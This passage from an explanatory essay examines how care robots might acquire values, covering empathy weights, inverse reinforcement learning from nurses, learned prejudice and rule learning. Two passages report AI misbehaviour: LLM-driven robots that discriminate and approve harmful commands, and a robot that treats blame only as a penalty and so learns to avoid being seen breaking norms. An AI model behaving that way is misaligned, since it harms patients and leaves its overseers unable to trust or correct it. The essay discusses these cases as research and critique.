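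Baraglia had 18 people arrange objects on a table with a robot. The pairs performed best when the robot helped whenever it could. People preferred a robot that helped when they asked to one that waited until it detected a problem.

### Caring about someone who takes advantage

An agent that gives weight to others' states can also be exploited. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

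Their agents use active inference, which is related to predictive coding. Each agent chooses actions based on how well the expected results fit its preferences and how much it expects to learn. It gives a weight of 1 − λ to its own payoff and λ to its partner's. Like w, λ sets how much the partner's payoff counts, but on a different scale. A w of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of one third, and a λ of 0.5 means both players count equally.

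The main result agrees with Yoshida and Man's. Pairs of agents that learned to predict each other but had a λ of zero never settled into cooperation. At a λ of 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But how much concern an agent needs depends on the situation. Both agents cooperated in about 20 per cent of rounds at a λ of 0.3 and 53 per cent at 0.4, so the weight that worked for sharing food would probably fail here more often than not.

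The model also gives a clear example of exploitation. An agent with λ at 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that cared only about itself, and scored almost 5 points less than that partner per round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated.

Because of the payoffs, this agent needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4, which is worth doing once λ passes 0.2. If the partner cooperates, it lowers the agent's score by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so λ must exceed 0.4.

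Better prediction did help with some partners. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with one that copied its previous move, and kept λ at 0.3. When the agent started planning two moves ahead, it cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds, up from 47, because it could now foresee that its partner would return its cooperation. Foresight can therefore partly replace concern among agents that return favours, but many hospital patients cannot return them.

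Zhao and colleagues tested a cruder kind of exploitation by adding an agent that pretended to be in danger half the time. Over ten trials, the empathic agent made 124 useful rescues and 63 pointless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. They then added cognitive empathy, so that the agent also checked whether the other's surroundings were the kind it had itself found distressing. After that, it was no longer fooled, though Zhao and colleagues admit that the deception was easy to detect.

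On a ward, such a check would wrongly classify the patient with shingles as faking, because he shows pain at a light touch that would not hurt the robot. Making a robot harder to fool requires deciding how often it may ignore someone who really is in pain.

### Could evolution or learning set the weight?

In all these empathy models, the agent learns something about how to read others or what to do. Yoshida and Man's possessor learned to decode expressions, Zhao's agent learned what another's red colour meant, and Albarracin's agents inferred what kind of partner they had. None of them learned that another's state should matter to them. The designers made it matter, through a w of 0.5, a λ or an empathic reward. In the earlier version of their study, Yoshida and Man called their coupling term "hypothetical" and concluded that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis to help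 others.

An agent can learn part of what it needs to share another's distress. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small neural networks on a cooperative game and found units that responded both to a player's own distress and to the other player's. These units appeared when the network was a suitable size and the experiment coupled self and other, so the coupling was again part of the design. Such units don't necessarily lead an agent to help, because their effect depends on what else the network has learned to do with the signal.

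Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, go further and let the agent adjust the weight from experience. Their agents give part of their reward to other players, and give more to those who seem friendly. An agent estimates another player's friendliness by how much better off it is than if that player had acted differently. This protects the agent from cheats, but the delirious patient would receive little. The agent learns how much to give each player, but Kong and colleagues chose the rule that friendlier players get more.

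An agent could in theory learn the whole weight from scratch, but it would need a standard for comparing values of w. If the standard is its own energy, the possessor in the food-sharing game will set w to zero, because eating is always best for it. If the standard is its trainers' approval, it will learn whatever weight they approve of, so the trainers will have supplied the link.

Evolution presumably gave people their concern for others without anyone choosing a standard. Baraglia and colleagues mention two of the usual explanations in their 2014 paper: helping relatives spreads the family's traits, and helping others can benefit the helper later if they return the favour. The first has a mathematical form, Hamilton's rule, which partly resembles the coupling formula but counts offspring rather than hunger. Under this rule, selection favours helping a relative when r × b is greater than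 c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 0.5, which happens to equal Yoshida and Man's w.

Researchers could let a population of simulated agents evolve their own weights. Concern would probably spread if the agents mostly met relatives or partners who returned favours, and die out if they mostly met strangers who took the food and left. So the result would depend heavily on the world the researchers built. A care robot has no relatives, and its patients seldom get the chance to repay it. To evolve concern for them, engineers would have to copy the robots that treated patients well, so they would still be choosing the value themselves, but indirectly.

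This does not make a robot's concern less genuine than a child's, since children do not choose theirs either, but it does limit what Pitti can claim. Engineers may be able to avoid coding any abstract ethical rule, but they, or the process they set up, must still determine whose states count and by how much. This looked easy in the simulations because most of them included only one other agent. A robot with thirty patients and a weight of 0.5 for each would count their combined needs fifteen times as heavily as its own, and might well run out of battery on its way to the next patient.

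## Can a robot learn values by watching what people do?

In the simulations of empathy, designers chose how much another agent's need should count. A robot could instead learn this from people. If it watched nurses for long enough, it might work out how much effort they make for a patient and then make about as much itself. It would not need to be given a rule or to share anyone's feelings.

### Copying actions and inferring aims

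Suppose a nurse always puts one patient's water jug on the left of the bed because the patient cannot use her right arm. A robot that copies the action will put every patient's jug on the left, while one that infers the aim will put each jug where that patient can reach it. Matching movements, as the arm-waving robots did, is not enough to work out the aim.

The usual technique for inferring aims is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would score well. In a tennis example from the University of Washington, an ordinary reinforcement learner gets a reward when it scores a point, whereas an inverse learner watches professionals and infers that they are trying to score points.

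Suppose a patient on a ward is cold, and a blanket from the cupboard would spare him ten minutes of shivering. Fetching it takes the nurse two minutes. If she counts each minute of walking as a loss of 1 and each minute of shivering spared as a gain of w, fetching the blanket is worth 10w − 2 to her and leaving it is worth 0. A robot that sees her fetch it can infer that w is at least 0.2. If she would not walk six minutes to the laundry for the same blanket, w is at most 0.6.

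Real nurses are less consistent than this. A common version of the technique, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so the nurse fetches the blanket with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(10w − 2))

If she fetches it 73 times out of 100, w is about 0.3. The robot can now act in situations it has never observed. If it has some reason to count thirst in the same way as shivering, it would walk for one minute to spare a patient five minutes of thirst, since 5 × 0.3 is more than 1.

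### Learning how much to share

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning so that an AI could learn altruism from people. They argue that a universal moral code for AI would be hard to write because cultures differ, so a machine should absorb the values of the community it works in, as a child does. Co-author Andrew Meltzoff, the psychologist behind the "like me" account of infants, told the University of Washington that children's values are more "caught" than "taught".

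The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier studies had found Latino Americans to be more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected them to share more. Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which they had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as they could. Each soup required three onions and earned ten points when delivered. In the kitchen next door, another chef had to walk much further for onions. Participants could leave an onion for this chef on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time they could have used to score points. The other chef called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. Participants did not know it was a program.

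In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of about one onion for every four soups delivered (0.24 per soup), while White participants shared about one for every seven (0.14). The difference was statistically significant, but it was much smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21).

Oliveira and colleagues then trained agents on 2,958 short sequences from this round. Each sequence began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Only 476 ended on the counter. The training went as follows:

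1. A program described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion.
2. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward. At first the rewards were arbitrary.
3. An agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise this reward.
4. The program compared how often the agent and the participants got into each situation, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. It then went back to step 3.

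The researchers trained one reward function on each group. For comparison, they trained two more, one on sequences in which people always shared and one on sequences in which they never did. On a scale where onions in the agent's own pot were worth 1, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the one trained on White participants. These numbers play the same role as the weight w in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, but they were learned from people's behavior. They don't measure generosity directly, because one is more than three times the other, while the groups' actual sharing differed by a factor of less than two.

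### From onions to money

To test whether the learned values would carry over to new situations, the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways, without training the agents further. Sharing was quicker than cooking in some layouts and slower in others. They measured each agent's altruism by dividing the average reward it assigned to sequences ending in sharing by the average for sequences ending in its own pot. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher ratio in every layout.

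A harder test, called "Keep or Donate", involves money instead of onions. The learning agent starts with 5 units and another agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have to pay 1 unit, or occasionally 2. Every 6 to 10 steps, the learning agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other receives only 2. At each step, the learning agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. On average it earns only slightly more than it spends, so it has little to give away.

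The agent's reward used the values from the cooking game. Having money added 1, the other agent's having money added 0.27 (the Latino weight) or 0.08 (the White weight), and running out of money subtracted 1. An agent's reward was therefore 2 lower when it was broke than when it had money. Suppose donating a unit would keep the other agent solvent for one extra step but might leave the donor broke for one step later on. Ignoring everything else, an agent with the Latino weight should donate if that risk is below 13.5 per cent, and one with the White weight only if it is below 4 per cent. In the simulations, the agent with the Latino weight did donate more often.

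This transfer is less impressive than it first appears, because Oliveira and colleagues decided by hand that "other agent has onion" corresponds to "other agent has the resource". Recognising that a short-handed cook and a poor stranger are in a similar position is most of what makes a value general, and the agent did not do it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future agents should learn such features themselves. They also did not check whether Latino and White people differ in the same way when they play the donation game. If they don't, the agents carried over a difference that the groups themselves do not show in that game.

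The study covered two groups, one value and one simple game. The researchers paid everyone a flat fee of about two dollars, so participants who shared gave up points but no money. The researchers measured only behaviour, and did not ask participants what they believed about the other chef or why they shared.

The choice of groups also matters. Men shared more than women in the first round, and this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group. The researchers confirmed that Latino participants still shared significantly more, but they could have divided the data by gender instead and trained a "male" and a "female" agent in the same way. Somebody has to decide which group a robot should learn from, and the right choice is not obvious in a ward where patients come from different backgrounds.

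What the agents learned was not very stable in people either. After the first round, participants swapped kitchens, and the program gave onions to a random half of them. When they returned to the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others did not. A robot that learned from the third round would have learned different values from the same people than one that learned from the first.

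### One behaviour, many explanations

Even a robot that knew everything about how people behave could not be sure what they value. The nurse who fetches the blanket 73 per cent of the time shows why. The earlier calculation assumed that she usually picks the option she thinks better, and made mistakes of a particular size. Other combinations of aims and errors fit her behaviour exactly as well:

| What the nurse wants | How she chooses | Chance that she fetches the blanket |
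|---|---|---|
| To spare patients discomfort, with w = 0.3 | Usually picks the better option | 73% |
| To spare patients discomfort, with w = 0.5 | Makes more mistakes | 73% |
| Patients to shiver, and long walks for herself | Usually picks the option that is worse by her own standards | 73% |
| Nothing | Follows a habit | 73% |

Watching the nurse in more situations would help separate the first two explanations, because if she makes more mistakes, she will also take more pointless walks. But no amount of watching can rule out the perverse nurse, who has the opposite aims and fails at them as reliably as the kind nurse succeeds at hers. The two reversals cancel out, so both nurses behave the same way in every situation. Watching also can't rule out the nurse with no aims, because her habits can be whatever the robot observes.

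Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot work out a person's values from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation. They call whatever turns a person's aims into behaviour, including biases and mistakes, a "planner". For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

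A robot that acts on its guess about what a person values could make a serious mistake. Unless it makes assumptions about how rational the person is, it can never rule out every reward function under which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that describes the nurse as a creature of habit needs little more than a list of what she does. One that describes her as a kind person with human failings also has to specify those failings, which can be very particular. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate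 than for wine. The perverse nurse is about as simple to describe as the kind one, since reversing both her aims and her choices takes only a few extra symbols.

They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his hand is better. Alice makes the same move in both cases, though her aims are opposite. If she were a computer program, reading her code might show which aim she had, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented that, but nobody can yet read a nurse's brain in this way.

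### What breaks the tie

People infer one another's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not get from observation alone, and that a machine needs them too. They use the term "normative assumptions" because these assumptions define what counts as a reasonable aim or a mistake.

Suppose the nurse fetches the blanket 73 per cent of the time by day but only 50 per cent at night. She may care less about patients at night, in which case w falls to 0.2, or she may be so tired that she chooses more or less at random. If the robot assumes that people's concern for others does not depend on the time of day, it will treat the night-time figure as a mistake and go on fetching blankets. Most people would make the same assumption, though it does not come from the data.

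The "like me" inference makes an assumption of this kind, that people's actions and aims are connected in the same way as the robot's own. Pitti and Asada could answer that a robot that grew up with a body and needs similar to ours might start with roughly the right assumptions. But a robot that never gets tired could not infer from its own experience that the night nurse is exhausted.

A machine can learn values quite well by watching behaviour if enough structure is built in. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, and that λ stays the same whoever the others are. A negative λ means that the agent wants others to do badly. They prove that, under certain conditions, watching agents in different groups is enough to separate what they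 want for themselves from what they want for others. For example, a cook who keeps blocking the stove may like to be near it, or may be trying to annoy a colleague. If the cook blocks it whoever is on shift, including colleagues who don't need it, spite becomes less likely.

They tested this on three simulated chefs who worked in pairs and were all indifferent or slightly hostile to each other. Their method estimated the chefs' own rewards with an error of 0.016 when given data from all three pairs and 0.225 when given data from only one, on a scale where random guessing has an expected error of 1. They could then build an AI chef that helped its partner, although it had learned only from unhelpful chefs. With an earlier method, increasing the AI's altruism did not help its partner and sometimes made things worse, because the method had misidentified the partner's own rewards.

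This is encouraging for teaching robots values from flawed people. But the simulated chefs were designed to fit the researchers' formula, and real people may not fit it. Someone may be kind to patients, curt with colleagues and hostile to one manager. The method also learned what each chef wanted, but the researchers chose how altruistic the new chef should be, which leaves open how much a robot ought to care about others.

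### When people fall short

Even if a robot worked out what people are trying to do, it might still learn the wrong values, because people often act against their own standards. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that a faithful learner will copy people's vices along with their virtues.

They describe a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer. The customer gains 30 by buying it, or 60 by stealing it, minus a penalty of 100 if caught. Stealing therefore gains the customer more on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent. A machine that learns its reward function by watching such customers will learn to shoplift.

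Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call learning values by watching people "mimetic" and contrast it with "anchored" learning, which ties a machine to values such as honesty and fairness. A mimetic machine would be only as honest as the average person, and most people cheat a little. It might also learn to rationalise its conduct, as people do.

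One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were considerate. They suggest that the same method could produce a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, add that the engineers made an ethical choice, by their own standards, when they selected well-behaved pedestrians for the wheelchair to learn from.

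These examples reflect an old philosophical point, usually credited to David Hume, that statements about what is do not by themselves establish what ought to be. "Few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is right. Kim and colleagues argue against adding the premise that machines ought to have human values, on the grounds that people do not want machines to have all the values they observe in other people.

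Armstrong and Mindermann also refer to Hume, but they ask how to get from what people do to what they want, while Kim and colleagues ask how to get from what people want to what is right. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their behaviour from their ideal preferences and from values. A nurse who smokes by the ward door reveals a preference for smoking, though on reflection she might prefer to quit. Whatever she prefers, she ought not to smoke where patients have to breathe the smoke.

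The objection is much stronger against the claim that observed behaviour can justify a value than against the claim that a robot can learn good behaviour from good people. Kim and colleagues themselves accept that rewarding the right behaviour works for teaching children, and deny only that it amounts to ethical reasoning. A robot raised among considerate nurses could pass the behaviour test and perhaps the motive test. It would fail the reasons test, because it could not tell whether the nurses were right.

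Arnold and colleagues also doubt that a reward function can express every norm. Whether a nurse should give a patient a painkiller depends on whether the patient had one an hour ago. If the robot's description of the situation covers only the present, such as a patient in pain and a nurse with a tablet, it is the same in both cases, so no reward based on it can get both right. Engineers can add the patient's history, but they have to decide which parts matter. If they add everything, the robot never sees the same situation twice and has great difficulty generalising.

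### Learned prejudice

Prejudice is the most worrying vice for a robot to copy, because people may show it without noticing. Suppose the figures of 73 and 50 per cent were for two ethnic groups of patients instead of for day and night. A robot that took the nurses' behaviour at face value would infer that one group's comfort counts for 0.3 and the other's for 0.2.

The robot could then treat the groups even less equally than the nurses do. If the walk to the cupboard takes two and a half minutes, then by the same formula the nurses would fetch a blanket for about 62 per cent of the first group and 38 per cent of the second. A robot that removed the nurses' inconsistency by always picking the option with the higher value would fetch one for everybody in the first group and nobody in the second, since 3 is more than 2.5 and 2 is less.

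Robots have already shown learned prejudice, although they learned it from pictures and text on the internet, not from watching people. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested a robot that used CLIP, a model that matches images with words. The researchers gave it blocks bearing photographs of people's faces, and commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". Nothing about a face shows that someone is a criminal, so the robot should have left the blocks alone, but it made choices that differed by race. On key tasks, it did worse than a robot with its emergency stop pressed, which never acted on a stereotype. Hundt and colleagues recommended pausing, reworking or even winding down such methods until developers could show that they were safe and just.

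Hundt also worked on a successor to this study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), which tested the large language models that engineers now use to direct robots. It examined how these models behave with access to personal details such as someone's gender, nationality or religion. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model tested was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University when a journal published the study, described such robots as unsafe for general use. The models date from about 2024, so newer ones may do better or worse.

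Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pick up prejudice in the same way, and point out that children also acquire racial biases by observing adults. They suggest filters that check what the machine learns from and what it does. Such filters are sensible, but whoever builds them has to know what counts as discrimination, and cannot learn that from the behaviour being filtered.

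### Praise, blame and correction

Defenders of learning from people can reply that these objections assume the robot has too little to learn from. Besides watching what people do, children hear adults praise, scold, apologise and tell stories about good and bad behaviour. If the night nurse apologises to the patient she left shivering, a robot has some evidence that she fell short of her own standard. If other nurses complain that one group of patients gets fewer blankets, it has evidence against giving those patients less weight.

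*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) describes a model trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. The model could then judge descriptions of behaviour from other sources without further training. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), a similar model steered a reinforcement learner towards socially acceptable actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews related systems, including some that learn norms through penalties.

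This is a good reply to the complaint that a learner can only copy what people do. From Goofus and Gallant, it can learn what people think children should do, which is much closer to a moral standard. But what people think is also a fact about them, and they may be wrong. They can be as biased in blaming others as they are in their own behaviour. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people judge the same conduct more harshly when they dislike the outcome.

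Much also depends on how the robot responds to blame. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), which is about training AI models, argues that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty for breaking it. In Arnold's shoplifter example, a 10 per cent chance of a 100-dollar penalty adds an average of 10 dollars to the cost of stealing, much less than the trinket's 30-dollar price. A robot that treats blame only as a penalty has a reason to avoid being seen breaking the norm.

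A robot could instead treat blame as evidence about how it ought to act, whether or not anyone is watching. That would be closer to what parents hope for, but the robot would again need assumptions to decide whose blame to believe and when. For example, a physiotherapy patient may swear at his therapist during the exercises and thank her a month later when he can walk. A robot that watched only the first session would conclude that she had done something wrong.

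## How could general rules come out of particular experiences?

A robot that reliably comforts people in pain may still have no rule about how to treat them. Suppose a patient asks a hospital robot to phone his daughter at six, and it agrees. At six he is asleep, and the daughter isn't expecting a call. Nobody is in distress, so a robot that acts to reduce the distress it detects has no reason to call. It also has no reason to help a patient on another floor whom it never meets. If two patients both wanted the only bed by the window, it would probably give the bed to whoever complained louder.

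### What a rule has that a habit lacks

To keep its promise, the robot would need several things that a habit of comforting people doesn't supply:

- Abstract categories. Failing to phone a daughter and failing to bring a glass of water look nothing alike, but both can be broken promises.
- A scope. The robot has to know who must follow the rule, whom it protects, and whether it covers only what they do or also what they let happen.
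- Exceptions. If the daughter has asked the hospital never to call her, the robot should not phone.
- Application to itself. A robot that disapproves when nurses break promises also has to count its own missed call as a breach.

Some roboticists have tried to get closer to general rules while keeping an embodied approach. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) centers on a robot that watches one person hit another. The robot should work out who caused the harm, feel something like anger or compassion, and perhaps step in. This adds causation and responsibility to Asada's scenario, and a robot that understood both would have some of the categories that a rule about harm requires.

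Balkenius and colleagues also want the robot to feel shame, which they describe as the expectation of social punishment. But they point out that people can be ashamed of things they did not do, so shame would be an unreliable sign that the robot had broken a rule. Shame would also fail in the phone call example, because nobody is awake at six o'clock to scorn the robot.

### Working out the scope of a rule

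Children acquire rules with all these features. Nichols (2021) argues in *Rational Rules* that they do so largely by statistical inference from what adults tell them. May (2023) reports in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that Nichols doubts children learn "respect your elders" the way a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner. Parents can state the rule, and only "a sadistic parent" would teach it by reward and punishment alone. Turing made much the same objection to teaching a child a poem with blows.

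Parents rarely spell out how far a rule extends, though. Nichols thinks that children work this out using the size principle: if several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities is the most probable, other things being equal. May gives the example of a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, always getting a number below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as a ten-sided one to produce that exact sequence. It would be a strange coincidence if a ten-sided die never landed on a higher number.

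The same reasoning works for rules. Suppose bruises on a ward come from ten kinds of incident. In four of them somebody causes the bruise, for example by gripping an arm too hard. In the other six somebody lets it happen, for example by leaving a bed rail unpadded. The robot is considering two rules:

- Narrow: do not cause bruises. Four kinds of incident break this rule.
- Broad: do not cause bruises or let them happen. All ten kinds break it.

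Now the ward sister points out some violations, and in each of them somebody caused the bruise. If she is equally likely to pick any kind of incident that breaks the rule, the probability of a particular series of n examples is

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds that break the rule)^n

For three examples this is 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by almost 16 to 1. How confident the robot should be also depends on what it believed beforehand:

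| Examples, all of causing a bruise | Probability of the narrow rule, if both rules seemed equally likely at first | Probability of the narrow rule, if the broad rule seemed four times as likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 38% |
| 2 | 86% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 91% |

A single reprimand for an unpadded rail would disprove the narrow rule. Until then, the robot can infer that a rule is narrow without anyone telling it what the rule leaves out.

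Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed this account as an alternative to the views that such distinctions come from emotion or from an innate moral grammar. They found that people who saw a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome, and were told that it broke a rule, took the rule to prohibit causing the outcome but not allowing it. One example is weak evidence, as the table shows, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also rely on what they have learned from other rules. Most rules they have met prohibit doing something, so they expect a new rule to do the same.

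That expectation could be dangerous in a care robot. May observes that people often wrong each other by failing to do something, such as repay a debt, wash the dishes or apologize. On a ward, such failures include not answering call buttons and not turning patients over. A robot that learned mainly from reprimands for rough handling could rationally conclude that neglect is allowed.

The calculation also depends on how the sister chooses her examples. If she only notices bruises that somebody causes, she will give the same reprimands whichever rule she has in mind, and the robot should learn nothing from them about how widely the rule applies. Similarly, if a robot has only heard people being reprimanded, the narrowest rule that fits its experience covers people but not robots.

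### How people do it

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to decide who has to follow a rule. They showed 480 adults an island with two made-up groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Four members of one group did something, such as wearing a ribbon, that the adults were told was against the rule. The experimenters varied that group's share of the island's population. If the group is a small minority and the rule applies to everybody, it would be a big coincidence for four violations to come from that group, so the adults should infer that the rule applies only to that group. The experimenters also tested 120 children aged five to eight, with the group making up 20 or 80 per cent of the population.

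The table compares how often people applied the rule to the other group with what an unbiased learner using the size principle would do.

| Share of the island in the group that broke the rule | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The judgments of adults and of seven- and eight-year-olds shifted in the predicted direction. Five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone, and the size of the group hardly affected their judgments.

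Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason statistically but start with a bias towards inclusive rules. The bias is clear, but a fixed starting bias doesn't fit the adults' answers well. If the percentages reflect how probable the adults thought an inclusive rule was, they must have started out favouring that rule by about 240 to 1 when the group was a small minority, but by only about 2 to 1 when the group was a large majority. It seems more likely that the adults adjusted to the evidence much less than the formula requires.

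The results are encouraging about children. They suggest that tribal rules can be explained without a tribal instinct, and that young children tend to extend a new rule to outsiders. In Asada's scenario, by contrast, the most developed robot sorts people into its own group and others. A robot that used the size principle with no bias would be far more parochial than a five-year-old. Engineers who wanted it to treat rules as universal until it learned otherwise would have to build in that expectation or teach it mostly universal rules.

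A learner also has to decide about actions that no rule mentions. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told people about mice on a farm with four barns, gave them rules about the red and yellow barns, and then asked about the green one. Adults rated the permissibility of visiting the green barn at 5.7 out of 6 when the rules prohibited mice from visiting the red and yellow barns, but at 1.9 when the rules allowed those visits. They apparently assume that a teacher who lists prohibitions has listed them all, and likewise with permissions.

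Children aged four to six showed similar tendencies, but differed from adults when the rules said that mice had to visit the red and yellow barns. Adults leaned slightly towards allowing visits to the green barn too, while 23 of 33 children said this was not okay. A hospital robot that reasoned like the adults would treat anything not on a list of prohibitions as permitted, including things nobody had thought to prohibit.

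### Is the evidence too thin?

The legal scholar John Mikhail, who co-wrote the barn study, doubts that experience alone can explain what children know about morality. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he proposes that people have a moral grammar, a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles that they use to judge actions. He compares this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that children are born with much of the structure of grammar.

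His main argument for an innate moral grammar, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children's moral judgments are subtler than anything they could have learned from the evidence they get. Partington and colleagues, who favour the statistical account, agree that the evidence is limited. Studies of conversations between parents and young children show that explicit moral instruction is rare and mostly consists of "no!" or "don't!" Yet children as young as three have a fairly subtle understanding of rules.

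Mikhail also uses trolley problems. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man in front of it. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail explains this pattern with two legal rules. One prohibits intentional battery. The other is the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Few parents teach their children either rule. Mikhail claims only that the evidence he reviews gives "modest support" to the idea of an innate moral faculty.

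Nichols has a good reply about scope. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended ones can infer a narrower rule by the size principle, without an inborn doctrine of double effect. This shows that the evidence is richer than it looks, but not that children actually learn the distinction this way. The island experiment suggests the youngest children do not yet weigh evidence as the theory requires.

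The statistical account also doesn't explain where the learner's concepts come from. To compare "do not cause bruises" with "do not let them happen", the learner must already have the concepts of a cause, an agent and a rule violation. The size principle only helps the learner choose between rules it can already formulate.

This matters more for robots than the dispute over what is innate. Pitti likes predictive coding partly because it is rooted in Bayesian inference, the method of updating beliefs that underlies the size principle. His robot could therefore use the size principle to get from many cases to a rule, which is one of the steps he leaves out. The robot might get the concept of a cause from pushing things and seeing them move, and perhaps the concept of an intention from its own attempts to reach them. It is much less clear what physical actions could give it the concept of a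 promise.

### Principles from ethicists' cases

Engineers can avoid this problem by giving a machine the concepts and letting it learn how they fit together. Anderson and Anderson (2014) built GenEth, a program that does this in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, names the ethically relevant features, scores each action on them, and says which action is better. The program then looks for a principle that matches these judgments.

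One of their dilemmas is whether an automated car should take over from its driver. In one case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane on a clear road. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the reverse, so the differences between the two actions are 2 and −2. The ethicist prefers taking control. In another case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The two actions differ only in autonomy, and the ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone.

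GenEth uses inductive logic programming. It starts from a principle so general that it ranks every action above every other, then raises the minimum scores until the principle covers every preference the ethicist gave and none of those preferences in reverse. If one set of minimum scores can't do this, it adds another as an alternative. After six cases, its principle had five alternative sets. One favours an action that keeps the car closer to the speed limit, unless that action does much worse at preventing harm. It therefore makes an exception for a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The program learned this exception from a case and can show that case as the reason for it.

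Anderson and Anderson then asked five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, and medical care. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched GenEth's, and on each question most of the ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched, and without that person the figure is 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, so this is a weak test of how well its principles generalise.

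The driving principle shows how generalising from six cases can go wrong. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and an automated system would keep the car in its lane and hit the child. One of the principle's alternative conditions favours any action that does better at staying in lane, so it favours taking control. Another favours any action that does better at preventing harm, so it favours leaving the driver alone. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that their few cases don't cover everything. If someone entered this case, GenEth would have to repair the principle, but someone has to think of the case first.

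Unlike any of the empathic robots, GenEth derives general rules from particular judgments. But it never has to recognise a harm or an infringement of autonomy in a situation, because an ethicist has already represented them as numbers.

### Norms from punishment

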